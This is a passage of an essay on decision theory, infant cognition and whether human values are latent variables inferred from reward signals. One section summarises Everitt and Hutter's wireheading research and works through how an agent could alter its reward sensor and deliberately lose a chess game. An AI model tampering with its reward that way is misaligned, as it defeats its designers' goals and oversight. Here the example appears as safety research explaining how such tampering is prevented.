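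The agent can still use expected utilities. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. The agent can calculate each figure in a line of arithmetic, without evaluating a whole history.

In a review that appears with Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also researches the theory of AI agents, agreed that utility functions shouldn't take microscopic physics as their input, but she doubted that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory solves the problem. Their theory doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions, or how observations should change the desirability of those propositions. Kosoy thought her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, solves the problem without giving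 up utility functions.

She also had a counterexample to the argument about computation. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, and mathematicians have proved that no program can compute that number. Expectations are easy to compute in Demski's case because he chose convenient probabilities. Demski later wrote that he had conflated three separate points, and that most of the insights were Jeffrey's.

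The central point doesn't depend on the button example. Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem shows that an agent can have coherent preferences without complete worlds to attach them to, and Kosoy's review doesn't contradict this. But the point is less of a break with older theories than Demski's title suggests, because Savage's states never had to be physical configurations. Savage even remarked in a footnote that describing a small world by its events alone, without states, would be more elegant.

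Wentworth's model is easy to translate too. If we define des(A) as the expected value of u(X) given A, the averaging rule follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Wentworth's X is complete only in the sense that it includes every variable in Ruth's own model, and lazy evaluation means she doesn't have to work through them all. In both accounts, the inputs are things Ruth can think about. They differ only on whether every full list of values for the variables must have a utility.

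Demski says that the framework makes no distinction between utility and expected utility. Even if doing without complete worlds leaves only Ruth's estimates and no actual utility, her desirabilities still attach to propositions about Joan, not to propositions about what Ruth believes. "Joan is miserable and I am sure she is happy" is a proposition in Ruth's algebra, and its desirability is 0. An offer to deceive her about Joan would therefore look as bad to her as it did before. The theory doesn't explain what makes "Joan is happy" true.

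### One person's propositions

A desirability function is defined only for the propositions in one agent's algebra. A physiologist's model of Joan might contain cells and chemicals but no moods. Ruth's desirability function has no value for a proposition from that model, such as "these neurons are firing in this pattern", and the averaging rule can't produce one from her existing propositions.

It could do so if Ruth added the physiologist's propositions to her own algebra and formed beliefs that linked the two. If she thought that Joan was 80% likely to be happy given the pattern, and cared about the pattern only as a sign of happiness, its desirability would be 8. But the 80%, which is what links the pattern to happiness, has to come from somewhere else. The pointers problem is partly about where such links come from and what makes them correct. Attaching values to propositions avoids the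 need to describe everything physically, but it doesn't solve this problem. Anyone who wants to combine Ruth's desirabilities with those of a person who thinks in different terms faces it too.

### When new possibilities come to mind

The same difficulty can arise within one person's life, since people think of things they had never considered before. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover this, because Bayes' rule only changes the probabilities of propositions the agent already has.

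In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. Someone who learns a fact rules out some possibilities and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Karni and Vierø applied the same idea to the discovery of new possibilities. Some probability shifts from the old possibilities to the new one, but the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same. In their theory, which is close to Savage's, the utilities of the old consequences also stay the same.

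Suppose it occurs to Ruth that Joan might move back to Leeds for good. She gives this a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 15. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the summer visit, the winter visit and the year in Perth fall from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.48, 0.16 and 0.16. If we carry the rule over to Jeffrey's theory and leave the three old desirabilities alone, "Joan visits" is still worth 8.5, because the averaging rule depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two kinds of visit, which is still 3 to 1.

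Other propositions do change in desirability. "Joan doesn't visit in summer" used to cover only a winter visit or a year in Perth, and its desirability was 2. It now also covers the move to Leeds, and its desirability is 7. This changed even though Ruth hasn't changed her mind about any of the possibilities she started with, so a rule that froze every old desirability would be wrong.

Sometimes the discovery divides an old possibility instead of adding a new one. Ruth has always given "Joan is happy" 10 points. She then reads about a drug that makes people cheerful and indifferent to everything around them, and decides that if Joan is happy, there is a 10% chance that the drug is responsible. Happiness from the drug seems to her worth only 2 points. She can keep 10 for ordinary happiness, in which case "Joan is happy" falls to 9.2, or keep 10 for "Joan is happy", in which case ordinary happiness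 must have been worth about 10.9 all along.

Jeffrey's rule allows both answers. The first seems more natural if Ruth had always pictured the ordinary kind, but then her old utility was for a narrower proposition than the one she thought she was evaluating. In Savage's terms, she has found that one of her consequences was two, and the utility of the old one doesn't determine the utilities of the new pair.

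According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that an incomplete set of preferences could be completed without violating any requirement of rationality. Ruth's preferences meet that standard on either answer, so it doesn't help her choose an answer.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected to reverse Bayesianism itself, because just thinking of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose Joan has been oddly secretive on the phone, and Ruth thinks it three times as likely that Joan is angry with her as that nothing is wrong. Then Ruth realizes that Joan may be planning a surprise for her birthday. If that would explain the secrecy, Ruth has less reason to suspect anger, and it would be strange for her to keep the same three-to-one ratio between anger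 and nothing being wrong.

A defender could reply that Ruth took two separate steps, first becoming aware of a new possibility and then reconsidering her evidence. But Ruth has learned no new fact about Joan, so it is hard to say what except the first step prompted the second. The rule looks reasonable as a default for cases like the move to Leeds, where the new possibility has no particular bearing on the old ones. The same objection seems to apply to desirabilities, since the thought of the drug might lead Ruth to reconsider what she valued about Joan's cheerfulness.

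Reverse Bayesianism also applies only to gains in awareness. It offers no guidance to someone who decides that something she cared about never existed, and it doesn't predict which new propositions a person will think of.

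## Which hidden variables do people actually posit?

Decision theory starts from a list of propositions and doesn't explain how people acquired them. Psychologists have tried to find out, partly by studying infants, who have had little time to learn and can't repeat what adults have told them. If five-month-olds already represent solid objects hidden behind screens and the goals of other people's movements, then objects and goals are good candidates for things that human values could be about.

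### Core knowledge

Spelke (2023) argues in *Précis of What Babies Know* that infants have at least six inborn systems for understanding the world, which she calls core knowledge. Each system deals with one kind of thing and centres on properties that nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or the intention behind an action. In Wentworth's terms, each system supplies a set of latent variables.

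| System | What it represents | A limit in early life |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solidity, continuous motion, existence while out of sight | Ten-month-olds who see a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from behind a screen don't expect to find two objects there |
| Places | Distances and directions | Disoriented toddlers find their bearings from the shape of a room and ignore a brightly coloured wall |
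| Number | The approximate size of a set | Newborns distinguish 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
| Agents | Goals, and the costs of actions | Three-month-olds don't expect a reaching hand to be after an object rather than a place |
| Social beings | Shared experiences and lasting relationships | Newborns attend equally to a human, a monkey and a sheep that look straight at them |
| Geometry | The shapes and uses of recognizable kinds, such as trees | Researchers have studied this system least |

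The duck and the shoe show how much an infant's variables can differ from an adult's. The infants noticed that the two objects looked different, but didn't use the difference to work out how many there were. An adult who loves a particular dog needs a variable for that dog, and would notice if a different dog came back from the kennels.

Spelke thinks these systems keep working in adults, automatically and outside awareness. Experimenters disoriented adults in a room without landmarks and asked them to find a hidden object. Many said they had guessed which of the four corners to search, yet they had searched only corners at the right distance and direction from the walls. People can evidently use a variable without knowing they have it, so asking them what they care about may not produce a complete list.

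### A box behind a screen

Infants can't answer questions, so experimenters measure how long they look at things. In a typical study, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until it loses interest, and then sees two new events. Infants tend to look longer at whatever is new or surprising, which gives some indication of what they expected.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used this method with 21 infants. A wooden screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infants looked only half as long as they had at the start, the experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose until it hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box.

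The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004), even though the 120-degree swing was the new one. If the box had ceased to exist for them when the screen hid it, the new swing should have interested them more. Another 22 infants saw the same two swings with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, and had no overall preference. Jean Piaget had thought that infants come to understand that objects persist at about nine months, when they start to search for toys under cloths. Baillargeon and her colleagues suggested that younger infants know the toy is there but can't yet combine lifting the cloth with grasping the toy.

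Fifteen years later, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that the infants might just have preferred a familiar movement. They wrote looking time as a general level L, with three adjustments. CS is added if the screen's swing differs from the one the infant got used to, and subtracted if it doesn't. CB works the same way for the presence of the box. P is added if the event is impossible and subtracted if it is possible. After an infant has got used to the full swing with no box, the predictions are

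impossible event: L − CS + CB + P

possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference is 2P − 2CS. It is positive if impossible events surprise infants, which makes P positive. It is also positive if P is zero and infants still prefer the swing they know, which makes CS negative. The 1985 comparison can't separate these explanations.

Bogartz and his colleagues therefore got 36 infants used to one of three events, then tested each infant on four events. They found that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times, but impossibility did not. In a second experiment, infants who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the model predicts if they were still taking that event in.

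This is a serious objection to the drawbridge study, but the 1985 control experiment counts somewhat against it. If the objection is right, infants should still have preferred the familiar swing when the box was to one side and P dropped out. They did, but only if they saw the full swing first, and only in the first pair of trials. There is also other evidence for early object knowledge. Spelke cites experiments in which young infants represented objects as continuing to exist after moving out of view, and others in which newborns and newly hatched chicks seemed to perceive objects in similar ways.

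Hood and colleagues tested older children in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* by dropping toys behind a screen and letting the children look for them. Two-year-olds took no account of whether a solid barrier would have stopped the toy, although children six months older did. Two-year-olds can reach behind a screen, so clumsiness doesn't explain this well. Perhaps infants represent solidity well enough to affect where they look but not to guide a search. This matters for values because a variable that can't guide choices can't yet play the part that Joan's happiness plays in Ruth's decision to write.

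### The goal of a reach

Amanda Woodward applied the method to goals in 1998. Nine-month-olds watched an actor repeatedly reach for the same one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The actor either reached along the old path and grasped the new toy, or reached along a new path to the old toy. The infants looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy, although her arm moved as before. Infants didn't show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the pattern for the human hand.

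*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports a later experiment with the same design. Infants looked for an average of 9.6 seconds when the agent went to a new goal and 7.3 seconds when it took a new path to the old one, and 19 of the 24 infants looked longer at the new goal. But their looking times did not match their predictive eye movements, so an infant who looks longer at a change of goal may not have used the goal to predict where the agent would go.

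Infants can also posit an agent they haven't seen. In *Knowing Who Dunnit*, Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007) showed seven- and ten-month-old infants a moving beanbag. The infants used its motion to infer where a human hand was hidden, but did not draw the same inference about an inanimate toy.

### Intuitive theories

Older children and adults explain whole areas of life by causes they can't see. Psychologists call these systems of explanation intuitive theories and often model them as causal diagrams like Ruth's, with unobserved variables such as weight, desire or illness. A theory is more general than a single diagram because it supplies the pattern for a diagram of each new situation.

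Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people judge physical scenes with something like the physics engine of a video game. Suppose Ruth wonders whether a stack of plates will fall. She can't see exactly where each plate sits, so her mind picks a plausible position for each one, applies some rough physics and notes whether the stack collapses. It then repeats this with slightly different positions. If the stack collapses in seven runs out of ten, she judges a fall to be about 70% likely. According to *Life and Understanding*, the model treats each simulation as a statistical sample and relies on elementary rules and crude calculation.

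People can use the same simulations to infer hidden properties. If Ruth sees a child shove a suitcase and it barely moves, most of the runs that match what she saw will be ones in which the suitcase was heavy. *When it all falls down* lists mass, hardness and friction among the latent properties that people infer, and adds that people can also infer past causes, such as a rolling ball that left a trail on a beach.

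People's predictions resemble the output of noisy simulations, but *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) also cites experiments in which people relied on quick, inflexible shortcuts that were good enough for the task. The resemblance alone doesn't show which method the brain uses. Someone who has seen many leaning stacks of plates could learn that they fall without ever representing the weight of a plate.

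For other people's behaviour, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed a theory in 2016 that they called the naive utility calculus. Observers assume that others choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost:

U = R(goal) − C(action)

Suppose Joan can walk to a nearby café at a cost of 1 or to one by the river at a cost of 4, and she goes to the river café. If she chooses as the theory assumes, R(river) − 4 is greater than R(near) − 1, so the river café is worth more than 3 extra to her. Then a flood raises the cost of reaching the river café to 9, and she goes to the nearby one. Now R(river) − 9 is less than R(near) − 1, so the difference in reward is less than 8. An observer who knew only the costs and her choices could infer that the difference is between 3 and 8.

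Ten-month-olds seem to make a simple version of this inference. In a 2017 experiment by Shari Liu and colleagues, which Spelke describes, infants saw an animated agent work harder to reach one target than another. When both targets became equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the agent approached the one it had worked less hard to reach, apparently because they expected it to choose the other.

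One difficulty with the calculus is that observers have to infer how hard an action is for someone as well as how rewarding it is. If Joan stays at home, she may dislike both cafés or have a bad knee. Even so, the calculus suggests that one person's values are a standard kind of hidden variable in another person's world model. Ruth can then care about whether Joan gets what she wants, not only about Joan's mood.

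### Relationships and helpers

Infants also learn who is connected to whom. In an experiment by Ashley Thomas, twelve-month-olds watched a video of their own parent imitating one of two puppets. Later, with the parent absent, both puppets moved their mouths and a voice called the infant's name. The infants looked towards the puppet that their parent had imitated. Infants who had watched someone else's parent did not. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) reports that infants draw similar conclusions from seeing one character help another. The infants watched an animated ball struggle to push a boulder up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it back down. A caring relationship is a clear example of a latent variable, and many adults value such relationships more than almost anything else.

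A famous 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to show that infants recognize helping and approve of it. The infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and report in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020) that 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, compared with 75% in a related 2011 experiment. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* reports two attempts to repeat that experiment, in which 62.5% and 50% of infants chose the helper.

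The largest test came from ManyBabies, an international consortium of infant researchers. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and included 567 of them in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a version where characters pushed a lifeless object up or down, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

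The ManyBabies result is strong evidence against a large preference for helpers in the hill experiment. If the true rate were near a half, the original result of 26 out of 28 would be very unlikely, so something about the original sample or procedure must have been unusual. The ManyBabies result is weaker evidence that infants have no preference for helpers at all. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found a preference using a different scene, with a ball, and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say that it is hard to tell whether the failure to replicate reflects the phenomenon, the method or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

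Even a reliable preference for the helper would need interpretation. In the original scene, the climber bounced happily after receiving help. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals*, mentions a study in which making the climber bounce after it was pushed down could sway infants towards the hinderer. Spelke suspects that infants may reach for the helper out of curiosity, because the helper ended a dull series of failures and let something new happen.

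The dispute is mostly about whether infants prefer helpers, not whether they can represent helping. An infant could understand that one character helped another and have no feelings about it. This is easy to miss when researchers use a preference to show that infants have a concept.

### Minds, essences and gods

Adults attribute more than goals to minds. In a survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, published in 2007, more than 2,000 people compared how capable characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot, a dead woman and God, were of things like feeling pain, feeling joy, planning and self-control. Two dimensions accounted for most of the answers. One, which the researchers called experience, covers feelings such as hunger, fear and pleasure. The other, agency, covers thought, planning and self-control. People rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, and God the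 reverse.

The two dimensions correlated with different moral concerns. People found it more painful to imagine harming characters with a greater capacity for experience, and thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death. Whether something has a mind is therefore probably too coarse an input for most people's values. Spelke cites the survey when she suggests that seeing someone as an agent and seeing them as a social being may compete for attention, perhaps in adults as well as infants.

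People also posit hidden natures in animals and things, a belief psychologists call essentialism. Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. The youngest children often said it was now a skunk, but by the age of about nine most said it was still a raccoon. For these older children, being a raccoon depended on something inside the animal or in its past. Biologists don't recognize any single inner ingredient that makes an animal a raccoon, so the hidden variable may not be quite what people suppose.

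Beliefs about hidden variables can affect what people want. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children a machine that appeared to make perfect copies, and offered to copy the soft toy each child slept with. Most of the children who agreed wanted the original back. The toy and its copy would have looked and felt the same, so the children's preference seems to have depended on the toy's history.

Gods, ghosts and ancestors are agents that people infer without seeing them, as the infants inferred a hand from a beanbag. Some psychologists of religion think that people are quick to infer agents from ambiguous evidence because failing to notice a prowler is more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one. That might explain why unseen agents come readily to mind, but people learn about particular gods from other people.

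The god in someone's working model may also differ from the god in their creed. In a 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people said that God could attend to everything at once, but when they recalled stories about God, they often remembered God finishing one task before turning to the next. If such a person wants to please God, it isn't obvious which description specifies the input to their utility function.

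### Innate or learned?

Spelke's evidence for inborn systems comes largely from newborns and from animals that experimenters kept from normal visual experience. Kittens reared in the dark, for example, came to avoid an apparent drop a few days after they first saw light, even though a sheet of glass made it safe to walk on. But depth is simpler than another person's goals, and the evidence for an inborn understanding of goals is more divided. Three-month-olds responded like Woodward's older infants after experimenters gave them practice at reaching for objects, which suggests that infants understand other people's reaches through their own. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) argues that infants can infer goals without this experience.

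AI models offer another way to test what has to be inborn. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues created in 2021 by turning infant experiments into tests for machines. One test checks whether a system represents an agent as wanting a particular object, much as Woodward's experiment did with infants, and another checks whether it expects agents to move efficiently.

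In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues gave a video model tests of this kind for physical objects. They had trained it only to predict missing parts of ordinary videos in a learned, abstract representation. Its prediction errors rose when objects vanished or changed shape, and even a version trained on one week of video did better than chance. So a system can acquire something like the object category without having it built in. That doesn't show that infants acquire it this way, since a newborn has seen far less than a week of video.

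The dispute over whether variables are inborn or learned matters to an account of values mainly because it affects which variables people share. If a variable is inborn, nearly everyone will have it, and two strangers can rely on it when they discuss what they want. Everyone may also learn variables such as solid objects and other people, because these are found everywhere. Variables that depend on a particular upbringing are the most likely to differ between people.

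### From a list of variables to values

Looking time is uncertain evidence even of which hidden variables infants posit. McMillan and colleagues point out that a long look could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Large samples don't remove this ambiguity, though ManyBabies researchers are now combining looking times with measurements of pupils and brain activity. Of the first four ManyBabies projects, only one clearly confirmed the expected effect, a preference for the sing-song way that adults talk to babies. That project used recordings in North American English, and the preference was stronger in infants who were growing up hearing that dialect. Such experiments can also detect only the variables that researchers think to test for.

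Kinzler and Spelke write that core systems "stand at the foundation of all our beliefs and values". This is plausible if it means that people build their later concepts partly out of early ones, but it doesn't follow that people value the early ones for their own sake. Ruth's mind tracks the approximate number of plates on a table, but she doesn't care about the number unless guests are coming. She cares a great deal about her pension, her marriage and her choir's reputation, and no infant has a variable for any of these.

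Culture constantly adds such variables. A football club can replace all its players, its ground and its owner and still be the club a supporter has loved for 50 years. The supporter needs the early ideas of agents, places and number to follow a match, but those ideas don't determine what counts as the same club or why anyone should love it. People who fully share a variable can also want different things from it. Two sisters might agree about every wish their grandmother had for her house, but only one might feel bound to carry out those wishes after her death.

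## Are a person's values part of their world model?

If people can share the same variables and still want different things, their values must also depend on something else. In Wentworth's 2020 model, this is a fixed utility function that the world model doesn't describe. Ruth can therefore be wrong in this model about whether Joan is happy, but not about how much Joan's happiness matters to her.

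People seem to make mistakes about what they want. Suppose Ruth has said for years that she wants to retire to the seaside. She rents a cottage in Whitby for a winter and is bored. She would naturally say, "I thought I wanted to live by the sea." Her remark describes a belief that turned out to be false, and researchers disagree on what such a belief is about.

### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell take remarks like Ruth's at face value in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They argue that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them as they revise their other beliefs. It isn't obvious what could count as evidence for beliefs about values, since no fact about the sea implies that Ruth should want to live beside it.

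Wentworth and Lorell treat reward as evidence about a person's values. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner receives a number after it acts and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Brains seem to have signals with a similar role, which respond to things like sweetness and pain. For Wentworth and Lorell, these signals are evidence about what Ruth values, just as Joan's cheerful voice is evidence about Joan's happiness.

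Their example is a plate of escamoles, ant larvae eaten in Mexico. A diner who doesn't know what they are enjoys them and raises her estimate of their value. When someone tells her, she pictures squirming larvae, and her disgust lowers the estimate. Then she hears that escamoles are very healthy. She already values health, so the estimate rises again without any new reward signal. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, and partly discounts the feeling.

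The last step is an example of what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 20% chance that escamoles go against her values, in which case she would certainly feel disgust. If she would otherwise feel disgust only 10% of the time, feeling it should raise her estimate from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 71%. But if an inborn aversion to insects would cause disgust 90% of the time anyway, her estimate should rise only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.72), or about 22%.

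Uncertainty about values then affects decisions the same way as any other uncertainty. After the cheerful call, Ruth was 81% confident that Joan was happy. Suppose she also thinks Joan's happiness is equally likely to be worth 10 points to her or 6, regardless of whether Joan is happy. The average is 8 points, so her expected utility is 0.81 × 8, or about 6.5.

### Values as fictional characters

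If Ruth estimates her values, there should be something she is estimating. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, also from 2024, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of a strange object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists outside the video, but a viewer can still recognize it when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch on it. The concept is useful because "many pictures of one object" is a much shorter description of the video than a list of every pixel. Readers can learn about Harry Potter in the same way, though he exists only in books and films.

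Wentworth and Lorell think that a person's values are fictional in this sense, and that reward signals play the role of the screen. On their view, Ruth's values exist to the extent that one consistent way of valuing things gives a short description of her reward signals. They accept that this is an empirical claim. If her signals had no such pattern, she would have no values to learn about. The comparison with Harry Potter applies only to Ruth's values, since Joan is a real woman in Perth.

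One reader objected that a concept can help with predictions without corresponding to anything real. Wentworth replied that latent variables are normally like this, and gave the example of the temperature of a gas. In the standard statistical model, temperature sets how widely the particles' velocities spread. Even someone who knew every velocity could only estimate the temperature, though very precisely, and the gas would contain nothing else to check.

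The analogy also distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and then a different one, the squirgle has changed. If the viewer notices a feathery patch that was there all along, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as changes in values, because they alter a person's reward signals for a long time. Their example of a change in beliefs is someone who thinks they value power, then finds they feel squeamish about stepping on others to get it. If they would always have felt squeamish about that, their values didn't change. A drug rush is neither kind of change. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer suspects a broken television, and someone who knows about drugs can likewise suspect that the reward signal is faulty.

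Another reader raised the case of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it, when it becomes rewarding. It would be odd to say that their values had changed, since they may have valued the right balance of salt all along. Wentworth agreed that they had, if that single value describes the signals better than two successive values would. But a description's length depends partly on the language used. A single value is the shorter description in a language with a word for the right balance of salt, but two values might be shorter in a language without one. Wentworth and Lorell's test therefore gives clear answers only when one description is much shorter than its rivals.

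A third reader imagined a person who loses all reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. Most people would probably try to restore something like their old feelings, which suggests that their values don't depend on the signals. Wentworth compared this to a messaging service that loses its main database and rebuilds it from temporary copies. The reward signals are like the database, which is normally the authority on what the messages say, and the person's remembered estimates are like the copies. This comparison explains why people would restore their old feelings, but people also train themselves to enjoy things they already think worthwhile, such as exercise, so their estimates shape the signals in everyday life too.

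### An earlier model with a real judge

Wentworth and Lorell point out that an idealized version of their model had already appeared in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by the computer scientists Everitt and Hutter. Everitt and Hutter wanted to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of earning the reward. For example, a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss could alter its sensor to always report 1. They compare an agent that wants only reward to a person who would enter Nozick's experience machine.

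In their model, a judge observes the state of the world, s, and gives a reward equal to u*(s), where u* is the judge's utility function. The agent doesn't know u*. It assigns a probability to each function that u* might be, and updates these probabilities when it receives a reward. It rates each action by the expected utility of its outcome under the updated probabilities.

Such an agent treats reward as evidence, but it can still wirehead. Suppose it can end a game in a neutral position or lose, and the judge gives 0 to the neutral position and −1 to a loss. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the judge scores this way and a 1/3 chance that a loss gets +1 instead. If the agent loses and sets its sensor to 1, only the second possibility fits the reward. It will then be certain that a loss is worth 1, so it loses on purpose.

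Everitt and Hutter's solution allows an action only if the probabilities the agent assigns to the rewards it will observe match those implied by its beliefs about u*. The agent is certain that it would observe a reward of 1 after tampering, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves 1, so the rule forbids tampering. They proved that an agent restricted in this way judges outcomes by its present beliefs about u*. A loss is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

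Wentworth and Lorell say that learning about values from reward lets people avoid wireheading. The chess example shows that this isn't enough by itself, because the first agent fails by trusting a sensor it has altered. Everitt and Hutter thought that an agent with an accurate model of such distortions would probably avoid wireheading without their rule, but feared that designers usually couldn't supply one. A person who knows what heroin does has part of such a model. Ruth also has no judge. In Everitt and Hutter's model, u* is a definite function that exists regardless of what the agent thinks, while Wentworth and Lorell's account has only the pattern in the signals.

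### Can the signals be wrong for a lifetime?

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx reached a similar view by asking what in a person corresponds to reward. He explains that reward has two jobs in standard theory. It drives learning, so in people it should be a simple, inborn signal. It is also what the learner ultimately aims at. If inborn responses to food, sex and injury do both jobs, then people pursue science and love only as a means to those responses. Hedonism faces a similar objection. If achieving acquired goals does both jobs, it is hard to explain how people acquired those goals, because learning them would seem to require an earlier goal.

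In de Font-Reaulx's account, the signals drive learning, while the aim is a latent quantity called basic value, for which the signals are evidence. Similarly, signals from the retina change a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

The mathematics of learning can stay much the same. In one standard rule, V(s) is the learner's estimate of the long-run value of situation s. When the learner moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the new estimate is

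V_new(s) = V_old(s) + [r + V(s′) − V_old(s)]

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with a reward r of 1. If all its estimates started at 0, its estimate of the sound's value rises to 1. De Font-Reaulx treats r as a noisy observation of basic value. Under standard conditions, the estimates still converge on the right values if the errors in r average out, but not if the errors are systematic, for example if r responds to sugar when basic value lies in healthy eating.

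Wentworth and Lorell would have to treat the sugar example differently. If a lifetime of signals favoured sugar, and nothing suggested they were faulty, sugar would be what the person valued. De Font-Reaulx allows the signals to be wrong indefinitely, but something must then make healthy eating the target rather than sugar. He defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says we can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy. He treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question, but the sugar example seems to need an answer to it.

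De Font-Reaulx, commenting online as paul dfr, also concluded that an agent who knows its reward signals may be inaccurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because later evidence may show that it was pursuing the wrong thing. By this reasoning, Ruth was wise to rent in Whitby before selling her house in Leeds.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might use the brain's learning methods, disagreed with Wentworth and Lorell in the January 2025 discussion of *What Is the Alignment Problem?*. He thinks the brain's real value function is a learned mechanism outside the world model. It scores thoughts and plans, and people do whatever scores well. Byrnes places this mechanism in the striatum and the world model in the cortex. An adult's world model may include a model of the mechanism, just as it includes a model of the adult's arm, but the mechanism and the arm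 are separate from the models of them. Very young children may have no model of their value function at all. Byrnes also asked how the brain would know which variable to act on if the value function were just one variable in the world model.

Byrnes also gives a different account of the drug rush. Some people who try a drug say it's wonderful and they want more, while others say it is hijacking their brain. He thinks the second group dislike the idea of themselves taking the drug, perhaps for social reasons, and so describe the craving as an intrusion. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he distinguishes thoughts about an activity from thoughts about oneself doing it, and either kind can be attractive or unattractive. If he is right, the feeling of having discovered a faulty signal may result from what the person already finds motivating.

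His other example is an allergy pill that causes fatigue. At first, the person may blame the pill for getting in the way of their work. As the tiredness grows, they may decide that they don't care about work and just want to sleep. The pill is affecting their reward signals throughout, but at some point they begin to treat its effect as their own wish.

Byrnes can also explain why people refuse addictive drugs without assuming that people infer their true values. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that the brain's reward system would respond strongly to such a drug. But people choose between plans with their learned value function, which can give taking the drug a low score. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as editing their reward function to agree with their value function. So the refusals don't favour Wentworth and Lorell's account over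 his.

Wentworth replied that people's thoughts about themselves are further evidence about their values. The brain expects something of real value to be rewarding both in itself and when the person imagines pursuing it. If only one of these is rewarding, the brain has reason to suspect a faulty signal or social pressure. Wentworth said that the mind contains an estimate of the true value function, as it does of any latent variable, but not the function itself. He guessed that the part of the world model that makes this estimate has a lot of inborn structure, but he didn't know the details.

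Someone who stays in bed after the alarm, knowing that they will miss their train, may say at that moment that this goes against their values. Byrnes concluded that people can desire what they don't value. Wentworth tentatively conceded that neither values nor estimates of values can be what directly controls behaviour from moment to moment. The concession weakens the 2020 model as a description of behaviour, because in that model the agent always does what has the highest expected utility.

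Byrnes's anatomy is also open to dispute. According to Fox and Loewenstein's *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), researchers have long debated whether brains explicitly represent the values of actions. Some critics prefer models that learn directly which action to take in each situation, but Fox and Loewenstein argue that even these models are not really free of value.

### Meat or dairy?

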